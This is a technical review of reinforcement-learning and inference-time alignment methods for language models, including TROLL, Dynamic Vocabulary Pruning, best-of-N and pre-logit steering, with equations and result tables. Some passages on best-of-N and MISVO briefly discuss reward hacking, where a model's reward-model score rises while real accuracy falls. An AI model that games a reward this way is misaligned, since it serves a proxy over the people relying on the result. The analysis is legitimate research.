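The KL version beat PPO and GRPO in every column, though its lead over GRPO on AMC with the smaller model is within the noise. The squared-error version trailed GRPO in three of the four columns, so convexity alone does not ensure a better result. Chen and colleagues attribute the squared-error version's weaker scores to noise in the advantages.

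The evidence for stability comes from training curves. PPO's gradient norm oscillated late in training, the probabilities of sampled tokens dropped sharply, entropy surged, and accuracy declined. The KL version's gradient norm and entropy stayed steady. On Qwen2.5-3B, the KL version matched PPO's accuracy with about half as many training samples.

Gains elsewhere varied by model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the KL version raised Qwen3-4B's length-corrected win rate to 32.9%, compared with 27.2% for PPO. It scored slightly lower than PPO with Llama-3.2-3B (25.6% vs. 25.8%) and slightly lower than GRPO with Mistral-3-3B (27.1% vs. 27.8%).

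The distillation baselines had the same teachers as LCO and did no better than GRPO on MATH-500, so access to a dense teacher does not explain the whole gain. But those methods train a model to copy the teacher, while LCO can go beyond it. A better control would use the same dense advantages in an ordinary policy gradient that sums over the vocabulary, but none of the baselines does this. The sampled-token test used smaller models, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, so its scores do not show how much of the main gain would remain without the dense signal.

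Stronger evidence for matching a target comes from a method without a dense signal. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, builds the target over a group of sampled responses:

$$q_i\propto p_i^{\rm old}\,e^{u_i}.$$

Here $p_i^{\rm old}$ is the rollout policy's probability for response $i$, rescaled so that the group's probabilities add to one, and $u_i$ is the response's standardised reward. The method, TPO, fits this target with a cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to each response's log-probability is $p_i-q_i$.

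Kaddour trained a small transformer on sequences of ten tokens, rewarding it only when the whole output was correct. TPO's final error was 7.4%, while an ordinary policy gradient with the same group size and standardised scores had an error above 99%. Removing the rollout anchor, $p_i^{\rm old}$, from TPO's target also pushed the error above 99%. In a similar task with sequences of eight tokens, TPO's error stayed below 2.3% whether it used each batch once or up to 16 times, while GRPO's ranged from 1.1% to 37.6%.

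The language-model results are less uniform. On GSM8K, TPO learned faster than GRPO, but both ended at about 85% to 87%. On graph-colouring puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B reached a training score of about 0.96 with TPO, while its score with GRPO stayed near zero for 300 steps.

Long responses may be harder for TPO. If one response in a group is $e^{20}$ times as likely as another under the rollout policy, a difference of 4 in standardised reward hardly affects the target. Kaddour has not tested TPO on models above 1.7 billion parameters or on harder mathematics benchmarks.

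### TROLL: projecting back into the trust region

LCO fixes how far each logit should move, so the resulting KL divergence depends on the starting probabilities. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) limits the divergence directly. It replaces PPO's clip and works with any advantage estimate, including one that covers only the sampled token.

Let $\tilde\pi$ be the network's current next-token distribution. TROLL finds the closest distribution to it that lies within a KL distance $\epsilon$ of the rollout policy:

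$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{p}\;\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\rm old})\le\epsilon.$$

If $\tilde\pi$ already meets the limit, nothing changes. Otherwise the solution is

$$\hat\pi\propto\pi_{\rm old}^{\,w}\;\tilde\pi^{\,1-w},$$

a weighted average of the two sets of logits, and a one-dimensional search finds the weight $w$ that makes the divergence exactly $\epsilon$.

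In the opening example, the distribution (0.521, 0.405, 0.074) has a KL divergence of 0.109 from the rollout policy. This exceeds TROLL's default limit of 0.05, so the projection reduces the logit shift from 1 to about 0.70, which gives the distribution (0.582, 0.335, 0.083).

The training loss uses the projected probability in the importance ratio and adds a penalty that pulls the network's output towards the projection:

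$$\frac{\hat\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\rm old}(y_t)}A_t-\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The software treats $\hat\pi$ as a constant in the penalty but differentiates through it in the ratio. Becker and colleagues emphasise that tokens beyond the limit therefore still contribute a gradient, whereas PPO's clip removes it. But part of that gradient vanishes. In the example, any shift above 0.70 projects to the same point, so raising the second token's logit further doesn't change the ratio. Changing the logits in other directions can still change the ratio, and the penalty moves the network back towards the limit.

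The limit applies to the projected distribution, not to the network that generates the next batch. The penalty makes the network less likely to exceed the limit by a large amount, but does not prevent it. The limit also applies to each token separately, so if every token in a 1,000-token response reached a divergence of 0.05, the divergence for the whole response would be 50. Li and colleagues' argument that a token-level intervention does not restore the guarantee for whole responses therefore applies here too, although TROLL, unlike a mask, pulls the policies closer together.

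### Making the projection affordable

To save memory, TROLL keeps only the most likely tokens at each position, stopping when they cover 99.999% of the probability or when it has kept 64. It also always keeps the sampled token. This usually leaves five to ten tokens. Every other token gets the same tiny default probability.

Becker and colleagues prove that if the divergence between the reduced distributions is 0.05, the true divergence is at most about 0.051. The proof assumes that the old and new distributions have the same top tokens with the same total probability. This is least likely to hold when the policy has changed a lot. In practice, a limit of 16 tokens with a looser probability cut-off hurt performance, while a limit of 256 with a stricter cut-off did not improve it.

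The extra training time was large only for the smallest model. With 256-token responses, each training iteration took 54% longer than with clipping for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 17% longer for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 9% longer for a 4-billion-parameter model. Memory use rose by 5% to 7%.

### TROLL's results

The main experiments trained Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO dataset. For Qwen3-8B, the final success rates on held-out problems from the same dataset and on a set of seven other mathematics benchmarks were:

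| Algorithm | Held-out, clip | Held-out, TROLL | Other benchmarks, clip | Other benchmarks, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 59.1% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 70.6% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% | 52.0% | 57.8% |

TROLL was better in nine of the ten comparisons, but it had some losses that the averages don't show. With GRPO, TROLL raised the AIME 2024 score from 43.9% to 54.7% but lowered the MATH-500 score from 88.9% to 81.2%.

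GSPO's collapse may be due more to its settings than to clipping in general. The published settings list a single clip value of 0.2. GSPO's average ratio rarely moves that far from 1, so clipping at 0.2 would barely restrain it.

On programming problems, TROLL improved on clipping by 7 to 18 percentage points across Qwen3 model sizes. It also worked better with old samples. When Becker and colleagues increased the data per round so that a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 64 gradient steps on it instead of 8, TROLL remained stable while clipping got steadily worse.

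TROLL and clipping each affected about 0.1% of tokens for most of training, so TROLL's stability does not come from restraining many more tokens. Setting TROLL's limit to 0.01 slowed learning but led to similar final performance, while setting it to 0.25 gave worse results. The experiments used only dense models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they do not cover mixture-of-experts models.

### Where repeated rounds lead

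LCO and TROLL both measure change from the rollout policy, so neither alone determines the final distribution. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that LCO's update with exact advantages converges to an optimal policy for any constant step size. In the LCO experiments, the trained policies scored higher than the fixed target in every column of the table, as expected if training continues past the first tilt.

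TROLL instead limits how far each round can move the model's token probabilities. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.0001 and rises as far as the KL limit of 0.05 allows in every round, while the other tokens keep their relative proportions. Its probability reaches 0.013 after one round, 0.062 after two and 0.42 after five, and it can approach 1 in the tenth.

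## Removing rare tokens from the vocabulary during training

LCO and TROLL take the rollout policy's logits as given, but the generation and training programs compute slightly different logits from the same weights. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) linked this mismatch to the collapse of four GRPO runs in which Qwen3-14B-Base learned to use tools. The runs improved steadily until their gradient norms exploded. Some of them took only one step per batch, so outdated weights could not be the whole cause. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, blame the least likely tokens and propose removing them from the vocabulary in both programs.

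### From logit errors to probability errors

Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. In a 4-bit number format, for example, adding 0.5, 0.5 and 2 gives 3 if the program adds the two halves first, and 2 if it adds them to the 2 one at a time (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*). A training program processes all the tokens of a response together, while a generator writes them one by one, so the two often add in different orders. Many generators also store intermediate results at lower precision. *Sampler Replay* (2026) found that the resulting differences inside a 4-billion-parameter model grow through most of the layers, then shrink somewhat in the last ones.

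Suppose the generator's logit for token $v$ is $z_v+\varepsilon_v$, where $z_v$ is the training program's logit and no error exceeds $\varepsilon_{\max}$ in size. The derivative of $\log\pi(a)$ with respect to the logit of $v$ is $\mathbf 1[v=a]-\pi(v)$. If token $a$ has probability $p_a$, then to first order

$$\log\pi_{\rm gen}(a)-\log\pi_{\rm train}(a)\approx(1-p_a)\,\varepsilon_a-\sum_{v\ne a}p_v\,\varepsilon_v.$$

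The coefficients on the right have absolute values that add up to $2(1-p_a)$, which gives the bound

$$\big|\log\pi_{\rm gen}(a)-\log\pi_{\rm train}(a)\big|\le 2\,\varepsilon_{\max}\,(1-p_a).$$

With $\varepsilon_{\max}=0.01$, the bound is 0.00002 for a token with probability 0.999, 0.01 for probability 0.5, 0.0198 for probability 0.01, and 0.02 for a probability of one in a million. It therefore explains why near-certain tokens are safe, but it is almost the same for a moderately unlikely token as for an extremely rare one. Under Li and colleagues' own assumptions, the divergence in the tail never exceeds $2\varepsilon_{\max}$, although they call it unbounded.

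Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive an exact version of the relationship:

$$\frac{\pi_{\rm train}(a)}{\pi_{\rm gen}(a)}-1=(1-p_a)\,(e^{d}-1),$$

where $d$ is the difference between the log-odds that the two programs give the token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the spread of $d$ changed by less than a factor of two while $1-p_a$ varied over six orders of magnitude. Most of the effect of a token's confidence thus comes from the factor $1-p_a$.

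### How the error builds up over a response

The gaps in a long response do not simply cancel, because the generator is more likely to pick a token when an error has raised its logit. If the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, Li and colleagues estimate the most likely gap for a sampled token as

$$\sigma^2\Big[(1-p_a)^2+\sum_{v\ne a}p_v^2\Big],$$

ignoring the small difference between the two programs' probabilities inside the bracket. The bracket is about 1.8 for a token with probability 0.001 when another token has 0.9. It is 0.5 for one of two equally likely tokens, and at most 0.0002 for a token with probability 0.99.

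For tokens sampled from the generator, the average gap $\log \pi_{\rm gen} - \log \pi_{\rm train}$ is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm gen}\|\pi_{\rm train})$. This is never negative, so the expected total gap grows with the length of the response. Without a correction, the contribution of each response $y$ to the expected gradient is wrongly scaled by $\pi_{\rm gen}(y)/\pi_{\rm train}(y)$.

Even when errors are small, extremely rare tokens need not be the main source of this total. For example, if a response has 1,000 tokens at probability 0.5 and ten extremely rare ones, then with $\varepsilon_{\max}=0.01$ the gaps can add up to 10 for the 1,000 tokens but only 0.2 for the rare ones.

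The case for removing the tail is stronger if a few errors are much larger than the rest. A vocabulary has over 100,000 rare tokens, so even occasional large errors have many chances to occur, and those that raise a token's probability make it more likely to be sampled. Li and colleagues' software discards a whole response if any token's ratio of training to generation probability is below $10^{-4}$, which requires a gap of 9.2 in log-probability, far more than ordinary rounding produces. Yu and colleagues found a heavy tail of large errors in mixture-of-experts models, mainly because the training and generation programs routed tokens differently, but the errors stayed close to zero in a dense model.

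The size of the errors may also change during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch depends on the current values of the model's weights and that smaller updates suppress it. A fixed $\varepsilon_{\max}$ leaves out this dependence.

### Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning step by step

Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning (DVP) repeats four steps at every position in a response:

1. Each program keeps the tokens whose probability is at least $\rho$ times that of its most likely token. Li and colleagues use $\rho=e^{-13}$, about 0.0000023, so a token stays if its logit is within 13 of the highest.
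2. The program replaces all other logits with a large negative number, −50 in the published code.
3. The softmax then renormalises the remaining probabilities. A kept token gets $\pi^{\rm mp}(v)=\pi(v)/Z$, where $Z$ is the total probability of the kept tokens and "mp" stands for min-p, the name of the rule in step 1.
4. The generator samples from its restricted distribution. The training program computes the gradient of $\log\pi^{\rm mp}_{\rm train}$, holding the set of kept tokens fixed, and any importance ratio is $\pi^{\rm mp}_{\rm train}/\pi^{\rm mp}_{\rm gen}$.

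A small example has four tokens, a much stricter threshold of $\rho=0.1$, and errors of 0, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.05 in the generator's logits. The training program keeps tokens with a probability of at least 0.06, and the generator keeps those with at least 0.059.

| Token | Training program | Generator | Training program, restricted | Generator, restricted | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
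| A | 0.600 | 0.593 | 0.612 | 0.605 | 1.013 | 1.012 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.318 | 0.963 | 0.962 |
| C | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 1.064 | 1.064 |
| D | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0 | 0 | 0.963 | never sampled |

Pruning prevents the generator from sampling D but hardly changes the ratios of the kept tokens, so it does not reduce their mismatch. If the generator keeps a token that the training program removes, that token's ratio is practically zero and the check described above discards the response.

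When the policy samples token $a$, the gradient of $a$'s restricted log-probability is $\mathbf 1[v=a]-\pi^{\rm mp}(v)$ with respect to the logit of each kept token $v$, and zero with respect to the logits of removed tokens. For example, rewarding A raises A's logit and lowers those of B and C, but does not directly change D's.

### What the restricted objective leaves out

DVP maximises the expected reward of the truncated policy, $J_{\rm mp}=\mathbb E_{\pi^{\rm mp}}[r]$. Two models that differ only in how they divide probability among removed tokens score the same, so the objective does not determine what the tail looks like after training. For responses of up to $T$ tokens and rewards no larger than $r_{\max}$, Li and colleagues prove that

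$$|J_{\rm mp}-J|\le r_{\max}\,T\,(1-Z_{\min}),$$

where $Z_{\min}$ is the smallest kept probability at any position. The proof follows from total variation, because truncating one distribution moves exactly $1-Z$ of its probability.

With rewards of 0 or 1 and responses of 16,384 tokens, the bound is informative only if every position loses less than 0.00006 of its probability. The threshold does not guarantee this, because if nearly all the tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary had probabilities just below it, they could together hold a quarter of the probability. Li and colleagues say that $Z$ is effectively 1 in nearly all contexts, but give no measurements.

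The probability held by the removed tokens also determines the risk of later sampling from the model without truncation. If they hold one millionth of the probability on average, about 1.6% of 16,384-token responses will contain one. At one ten-thousandth, the figure is 81%. A removed token may not spoil a response, but training has not taught the model to recover from it. Using the same threshold after training avoids the problem.

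If a useful token falls below the threshold at some position, the policy never samples it there and so cannot be rewarded for it. The program recomputes the kept set each time, so the token can return if updates to shared weights raise its logit. Excluding the token matters little in practice, because without pruning the policy would sample it less than once in 440,000 visits to the position.

### The DVP experiments

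Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems from the DAPO dataset. They sampled 16 responses per prompt, each up to 16,384 tokens long, and made one update per batch. The baseline was RLOO without correction for the mismatch. They also tested token-level truncated importance sampling, which caps large ratios, and masked importance sampling, which drops samples with extreme ratios. They tracked the KL divergence between the two programs and accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

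| Method | KL between the programs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Explodes early | Collapses |
| Truncated importance sampling | Mismatch persists | Suboptimal |
| DVP | Stable | Improves steadily |
| DVP with masked importance sampling | – | Best, 26.55% above RLOO's peak |

Every method used the check for extreme ratios, so the check does not explain DVP's advantage. But the results cover only one model and one threshold. The model, Qwen3-14B-Base, is dense, and Yu and colleagues found only small errors in dense models, so it is unclear whether large errors on rare tokens caused the baseline's collapse. Counting how often the baseline sampled tokens that DVP would have removed, and recording their ratios, would help to settle this.

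### Reusing the generator's mask

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also restricts the vocabulary in both programs, but for a different purpose. DeepSeek's generator uses top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. This improves the quality of the responses and, according to DeepSeek, helps keep their language consistent during training. The generator records which tokens it kept at each position, and the training program restricts the current policy to the same tokens.

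DVP lets each program compute its own mask, which is safer at DVP's very low threshold than at a stricter one. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) recomputed the mask for a generator that kept at most 20 tokens and used $p=0.95$. About 0.06% of the sampled tokens fell outside the recomputed set, or about six in a response of 10,000 tokens, and they added those tokens back. Reusing the generator's mask avoids this problem.

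Truncating only during generation causes a different error. In the four-token example, ignore the rounding errors and suppose that the generator drops D while the training program keeps it. As with any mismatch, the expected push on each logit is the average advantage $\bar A$ times the difference in the last column:

| Token | Sampling probability | Training probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
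| A | 0.612 | 0.600 | +0.012 |
| B | 0.306 | 0.300 | +0.006 |
| C | 0.082 | 0.080 | +0.002 |
| D | 0 | 0.020 | −0.020 |

A positive average advantage makes the policy more concentrated, while a negative one raises the probability of the removed token D. The generator can never sample D, so no later reward can correct the change. An importance ratio does not fix this, because it equals 0.98 for all three kept tokens and so only shrinks the update by 2%.

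GRPO's advantages average to zero over the responses in a group, but not over the tokens. Failed responses are often longer, so more tokens carry negative advantages, and entropy rises. Wang and colleagues show how this can feed on itself in a simplified model, with $k$ equally likely top tokens and $V-k$ equally unlikely others. When the generator keeps only the top $k$, the discarded probability $x$ changes at the rate

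$$\dot x=-\eta\,\bar A\left(\frac1k+\frac1{V-k}\right)x^2(1-x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a negative $\bar A$, doubling a small $x$ makes it grow roughly four times as fast.

This happened in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. When truncation was applied only during generation, accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 45.8% to zero within 50 steps, counting unfinished responses as failures. When the training program also renormalised probabilities over the kept tokens, accuracy was 69.2% at step 100.

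They then continued an existing run of a 9-billion-parameter model for ten steps, with four seeds. Accuracy at the start was 78.7%.

| Truncation | Held-out accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 75.3% | +0.215 |
| Generation and training | 84.2% | +0.035 |
| None | 84.0% | +0.007 |

The earlier part of the run used truncation only in generation, so some of the improvement may be recovery from the effects of doing so. Using truncation in both programs gave no higher accuracy than using none, which supports the simpler choice in *Stale but Stable* (2026) to turn it off.

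Top-p sampling also changes the target far more than DVP does. With $p=0.95$, it can remove almost 5% of the probability at every position, and at that rate the bias bound is uninformative beyond 20 tokens. A model trained this way learns to earn reward with truncated sampling and could perform quite differently without it.

### Rare tokens and exploration

Removing unlikely tokens seems to conflict with a finding in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed that GRPO gradually stops sampling low-probability occurrences of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however", which can start a new line of reasoning. They call these tokens reasoning sparks and distinguish them from noise, such as "cost" or "fine" in the middle of a mathematical argument. On average, the sparks were more likely than the noise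 throughout training.

Lp-Reg builds a second distribution by removing every token with less than 0.02 times the probability of the most likely token and renormalising the rest. It uses this distribution only as a target for a forward-KL penalty, so the policy can still sample the removed tokens. The penalty applies when a sampled token is among the least likely 1% in the batch, was not removed from the second distribution, and belongs to a below-average response.

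On Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg averaged 60.17% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.43% for GRPO and 50.40% for GRPO with an entropy bonus, all with one update per batch. These are the best scores during training, so they would not show a later decline. Without the noise filter, accuracy collapsed and entropy rose sharply. Huang and colleagues' results support protecting some unlikely tokens, but not the least likely ones.

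The methods draw the line in very different places. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.96:

| Probability of another token | DVP | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Lp-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Keeps it | Removes it | Can protect it |
| 0.001 | Keeps it | Removes it | Treats it as noise |
| 0.000001 | Removes it | Removes it | Treats it as noise |

DVP's threshold is almost 9,000 times lower than Lp-Reg's, so DVP keeps every token that Lp-Reg would protect. Top-p sampling does conflict with Lp-Reg, because in this example it would remove a "wait" with a probability of 0.03. Reusing the mask in training makes the gradient consistent but does not bring that token back. Wang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from truncation in a ten-step comparison, but ten steps were too few to reveal a gradual loss of exploration.

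## Steering a model before the softmax at inference

All the methods so far change the model's weights. A developer can instead leave the weights fixed and search for a good response to each prompt by adding a vector to the pre-logit before the model picks each token. This suits rewards that vary between users or are known only when the prompt arrives. The simplest alternative, which is hard to outperform, is best-of-N sampling, which samples many ordinary responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

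### From a vector to new probabilities

The last layer computes the logits $Wh+b$, where $h$ is the pre-logit and $W$ has one row $w_v$ for each token. Adding a steering vector $u$ to $h$ changes the logit of token $v$ by $w_v\cdot u$, so

$$\pi_u(v)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(v)\,e^{w_v\cdot u}}{\sum_k\pi_{\rm ref}(k)\,e^{w_k\cdot u}}.$$

Adding a vector to the pre-logit is another exponential tilt, but the developer cannot choose each token's shift independently. A vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens and the pre-logit has only a few thousand coordinates, so a vector that raises one token's logit also changes many others.

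In the running example, suppose A, B and C are single tokens and the pre-logit has one coordinate, with unembedding rows 0, 1 and −1 respectively. Any steering vector that raises B's logit then lowers C's. The second row of the table shows the steered policy that does best on the KL-penalised objective at $\beta=1$.

| Distribution | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
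| Reference | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Best steered policy, u = 0.56 | 0.632 | 0.317 | 0.051 | 0.368 |
| Tilted target | 0.462 | 0.359 | 0.179 | 0.538 |

Steering recovers less than a third of the possible gain and halves the probability of C, a correct answer.

### Best-of-N sampling as the baseline

The response that best-of-N returns is one of $N$ draws from the reference, so its probability is at most $N$ times its reference probability. The KL divergence from the reference is therefore at most $\log N$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove the tighter bound

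$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(N)}\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})\le\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Earlier papers treated this as the exact value. It is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to come up twice, but if there are only two possible responses, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$. The reference is the distribution the software samples from, so top-p truncation adds further distance from the full model.

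With right-or-wrong rewards and random tie-breaking, best-of-N gives exactly a tilted target. In the running example with $N=4$, all four draws are A with probability $0.7^4=0.240$, and B stays twice as likely as C, which almost exactly matches the target for $\beta=0.5$. The divergence is 0.45, below the bound of 0.64.

With graded rewards, best-of-N only approximately matches the tilted target. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, consider long outputs in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text and the reward is a sum of local terms. If $N$ grows exponentially with output length, the KL divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted target goes to zero. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the theoretical reward limit, but at high divergence this took almost 10,000 responses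 per prompt.

Best-of-N is also open to reward hacking. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows accuracy peaking and then falling as $N$ grows, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a well-chosen $N$ gives the best achievable win rate under mild conditions, but that too large an $N$ can still do harm. A softer version picks response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\beta}$, and its output distribution approaches the tilted target as $N$ grows. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, report that this softening helps most when the reward model is poor.

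Best-of-N already gets close to the highest reward possible at a given divergence, so steering cannot get much more. It can, however, move further from the reference model with fewer samples. Best-of-1,024 stays within 5.9 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take over a billion responses. But errors in a reward model do the most damage at large divergences. Steering is therefore worth using only if it beats best-of-N on a measure other than the reward it optimises, given the same time and memory.

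### Importance sampling over pre-logits

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, search for the steering vectors by trial and error. Their method, AISP, repeats four steps:

1. It samples $n$ sequences of perturbations, with one vector $v_t$ per token position. Each vector comes from a Gaussian with mean $u_t$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. The means start at zero.
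2. It adds each sequence to the pre-logits and generates a response, always taking the most likely token. The perturbations are the only source of randomness.
3. It scores the responses and gives each one a weight
$$\omega_i\propto\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_i}{\lambda}-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t\cdot v_t^{i}\Big),$$
where the second term corrects for sampling around $u$ instead of zero.
4. It replaces each mean $u_t$ by the weighted average $\sum_i\omega_i v_t^{i}$.

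After the last round, AISP returns the highest-scoring response from any round. In the first round, with $\lambda=0.3$, a response that scores one point higher than another gets 28 times as much weight. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, a single round becomes best-of-N over the perturbed responses.

These steps aim to maximise $\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, where $Q$ and $P$ are distributions over perturbations and $P$ has mean zero. The exact optimum is $P$ tilted by $e^{r/\lambda}$. AISP approximates this optimum with a Gaussian of the same mean, whose KL divergence from $P$ is $\sum_t\|u_t\|^2/2\sigma^2$.

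Each sequence of perturbations determines one response, so the KL divergence between the resulting response distributions cannot exceed the one between $Q$ and $P$. At the exact optimum the two are equal, because the tilt depends only on the response. For the fitted Gaussian, the response divergence can be much smaller, since a large perturbation may not change any token. In early rounds, the perturbations changed the most likely token at only about 10% of positions. The reference in both cases is also the model's output under zero-mean noise, not ordinary sampling. The penalty strength $\lambda$ therefore does not correspond to the usual $\beta$.

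In practice, Kanai and colleagues also loosen the penalty. They centre $P$ on $\alpha u$ instead of zero, which multiplies the correction term in the weights by $1-\alpha$. Their tuned values of $\alpha$ range from 0.999 to 0.99999, so the anchor is almost the previous round's distribution. As with a rollout anchor alone, further rounds keep moving towards higher reward instead of settling at a target for a fixed $\lambda$.

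The main experiments used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, two reward models and two sets of human-preference prompts. With 32 rounds of 32 responses, AISP earned higher reward scores than best-of-1,024 with top-p sampling in all 12 combinations. With half the budget, it was ahead in seven, behind in three and level in two. Two independent measures, which are better evidence than the reward scores, also favoured AISP. GPT-4 judged 100 pairs of responses per trial and preferred AISP in nine of the 12 combinations and best-of-N in one. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, AISP solved 41.4% and best-of-N 34.1%, although a general preference model chose the answers.

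Updating the weights added only 1% to the time for a round, but the rounds have to run one after another, which causes a delay. Processing several prompts together offsets most of it. With prompts sorted by length, AISP took 7.4 seconds per prompt and best-of-N took 6.8.

Kanai and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence between ordinary sampling from the steered model and from the original one:

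| λ | α | KL divergence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 140.9 | −2.15 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 19.3 | −2.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 18.9 | −2.75 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.98 | −3.37 |

A larger $\lambda$ cut the divergence sevenfold without lowering the reward. Only the last setting is within the range of best-of-1,024, and its reward is well below the −2.38 that best-of-N reached with Llama-3-8B on a larger sample of prompts. This fits the expectation that steering increases reward by moving further from the original model.

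### Minimally invasive steering

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, start from the KL divergence between responses. They look for vectors that maximise the usual KL-penalised objective, so the best choice is the steered policy with the smallest reverse KL to the tilted target. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the vector at position $t$ is

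$$\mathbb{E}\big[F_t(u_t)\,u_t\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[g_t\sum_{\tau>t}\ell_\tau\Big].$$

Both averages are over the steered policy's responses. Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$, and $\ell_\tau$ is the log-ratio of the steered to the reference probability at token $\tau$. The first term is the direct effect on the next-token distribution, which the software can compute exactly for any given text. The second term is the effect on later tokens. As in training, it is very noisy because it multiplies $g_t$ by a sum of up to several hundred random log-ratios.

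The matrix in the first term is the Fisher information, $F_t=W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W$, where $p$ is the next-token distribution. It measures how sensitive that distribution is to each direction of steering. The method, MISVO, averages this matrix over the model's unsteered responses, keeps the average $\bar F_t$ fixed, and replaces the KL divergence with

$$\frac12\sum_t u_t^\top\bar F_t\,u_t.$$

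For one token in one context, the surrogate is half the variance of the logit shift $w_v\cdot u$ under the reference. It is therefore zero when every logit shifts by the same amount, as it should be, since such a shift does not change the softmax output. In the one-coordinate example, the surrogate is 0.046 and the true divergence is 0.047.

Entesari and colleagues prove that the error in the surrogate's gradient, including the error from dropping the noisy term, shrinks with the square of the steering vectors' length. The guarantee holds only for short vectors. Suppose steering raises the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 by 10 and leaves the other logits alone. The token's probability becomes 0.69 and the true divergence is 5.7, but the surrogate is only 0.005, so a large push towards a rare token can go almost unpenalised.

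In each round, MISVO samples a group of responses and estimates the policy gradient, using the average reward of the other responses as each response's baseline. It then subtracts the penalty's gradient and updates all the vectors. It doesn't need to differentiate through the rest of the network. Like AISP, it returns the best response from the whole search.

The experiments covered 500 preference prompts, scored by a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, and 120 programming problems from MBPP+. Every method generated 256 responses for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the others.

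| Task and model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward, LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Preference reward, Gemma3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Preference reward, Llama-3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Preference reward, Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| Tests passed, LFM2.5 1.2B | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Tests passed, Gemma3 4B | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Tests passed, Llama-3 8B | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

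MISVO has the highest score in five rows and ties with best-of-N in the last. On the preference prompts, the same reward model guided the search and scored the result, so those gains may include reward hacking. The programming tests are harder to exploit, but they also served as the reward, so the last three rows measure how well each method finds a passing program when it can run the tests.

A further comparison on 100 preference prompts measured divergence from the 1.2-billion-parameter model. The figures are sums of the KL divergence at each token of the model's unsteered responses, so they do not reflect how steering changes which texts are generated.

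| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Steering with a sampled KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Steering with a penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | not measured |

The sampled KL penalty left the policy further from the reference than the surrogate did. A very noisy gradient might explain this, but the paper does not establish the cause. The surrogate improves on no penalty in both columns. Still, best-of-256 can move at most about 4.5 nats from the distribution it samples, so MISVO moved roughly ten times as far to gain 0.7 more reward.

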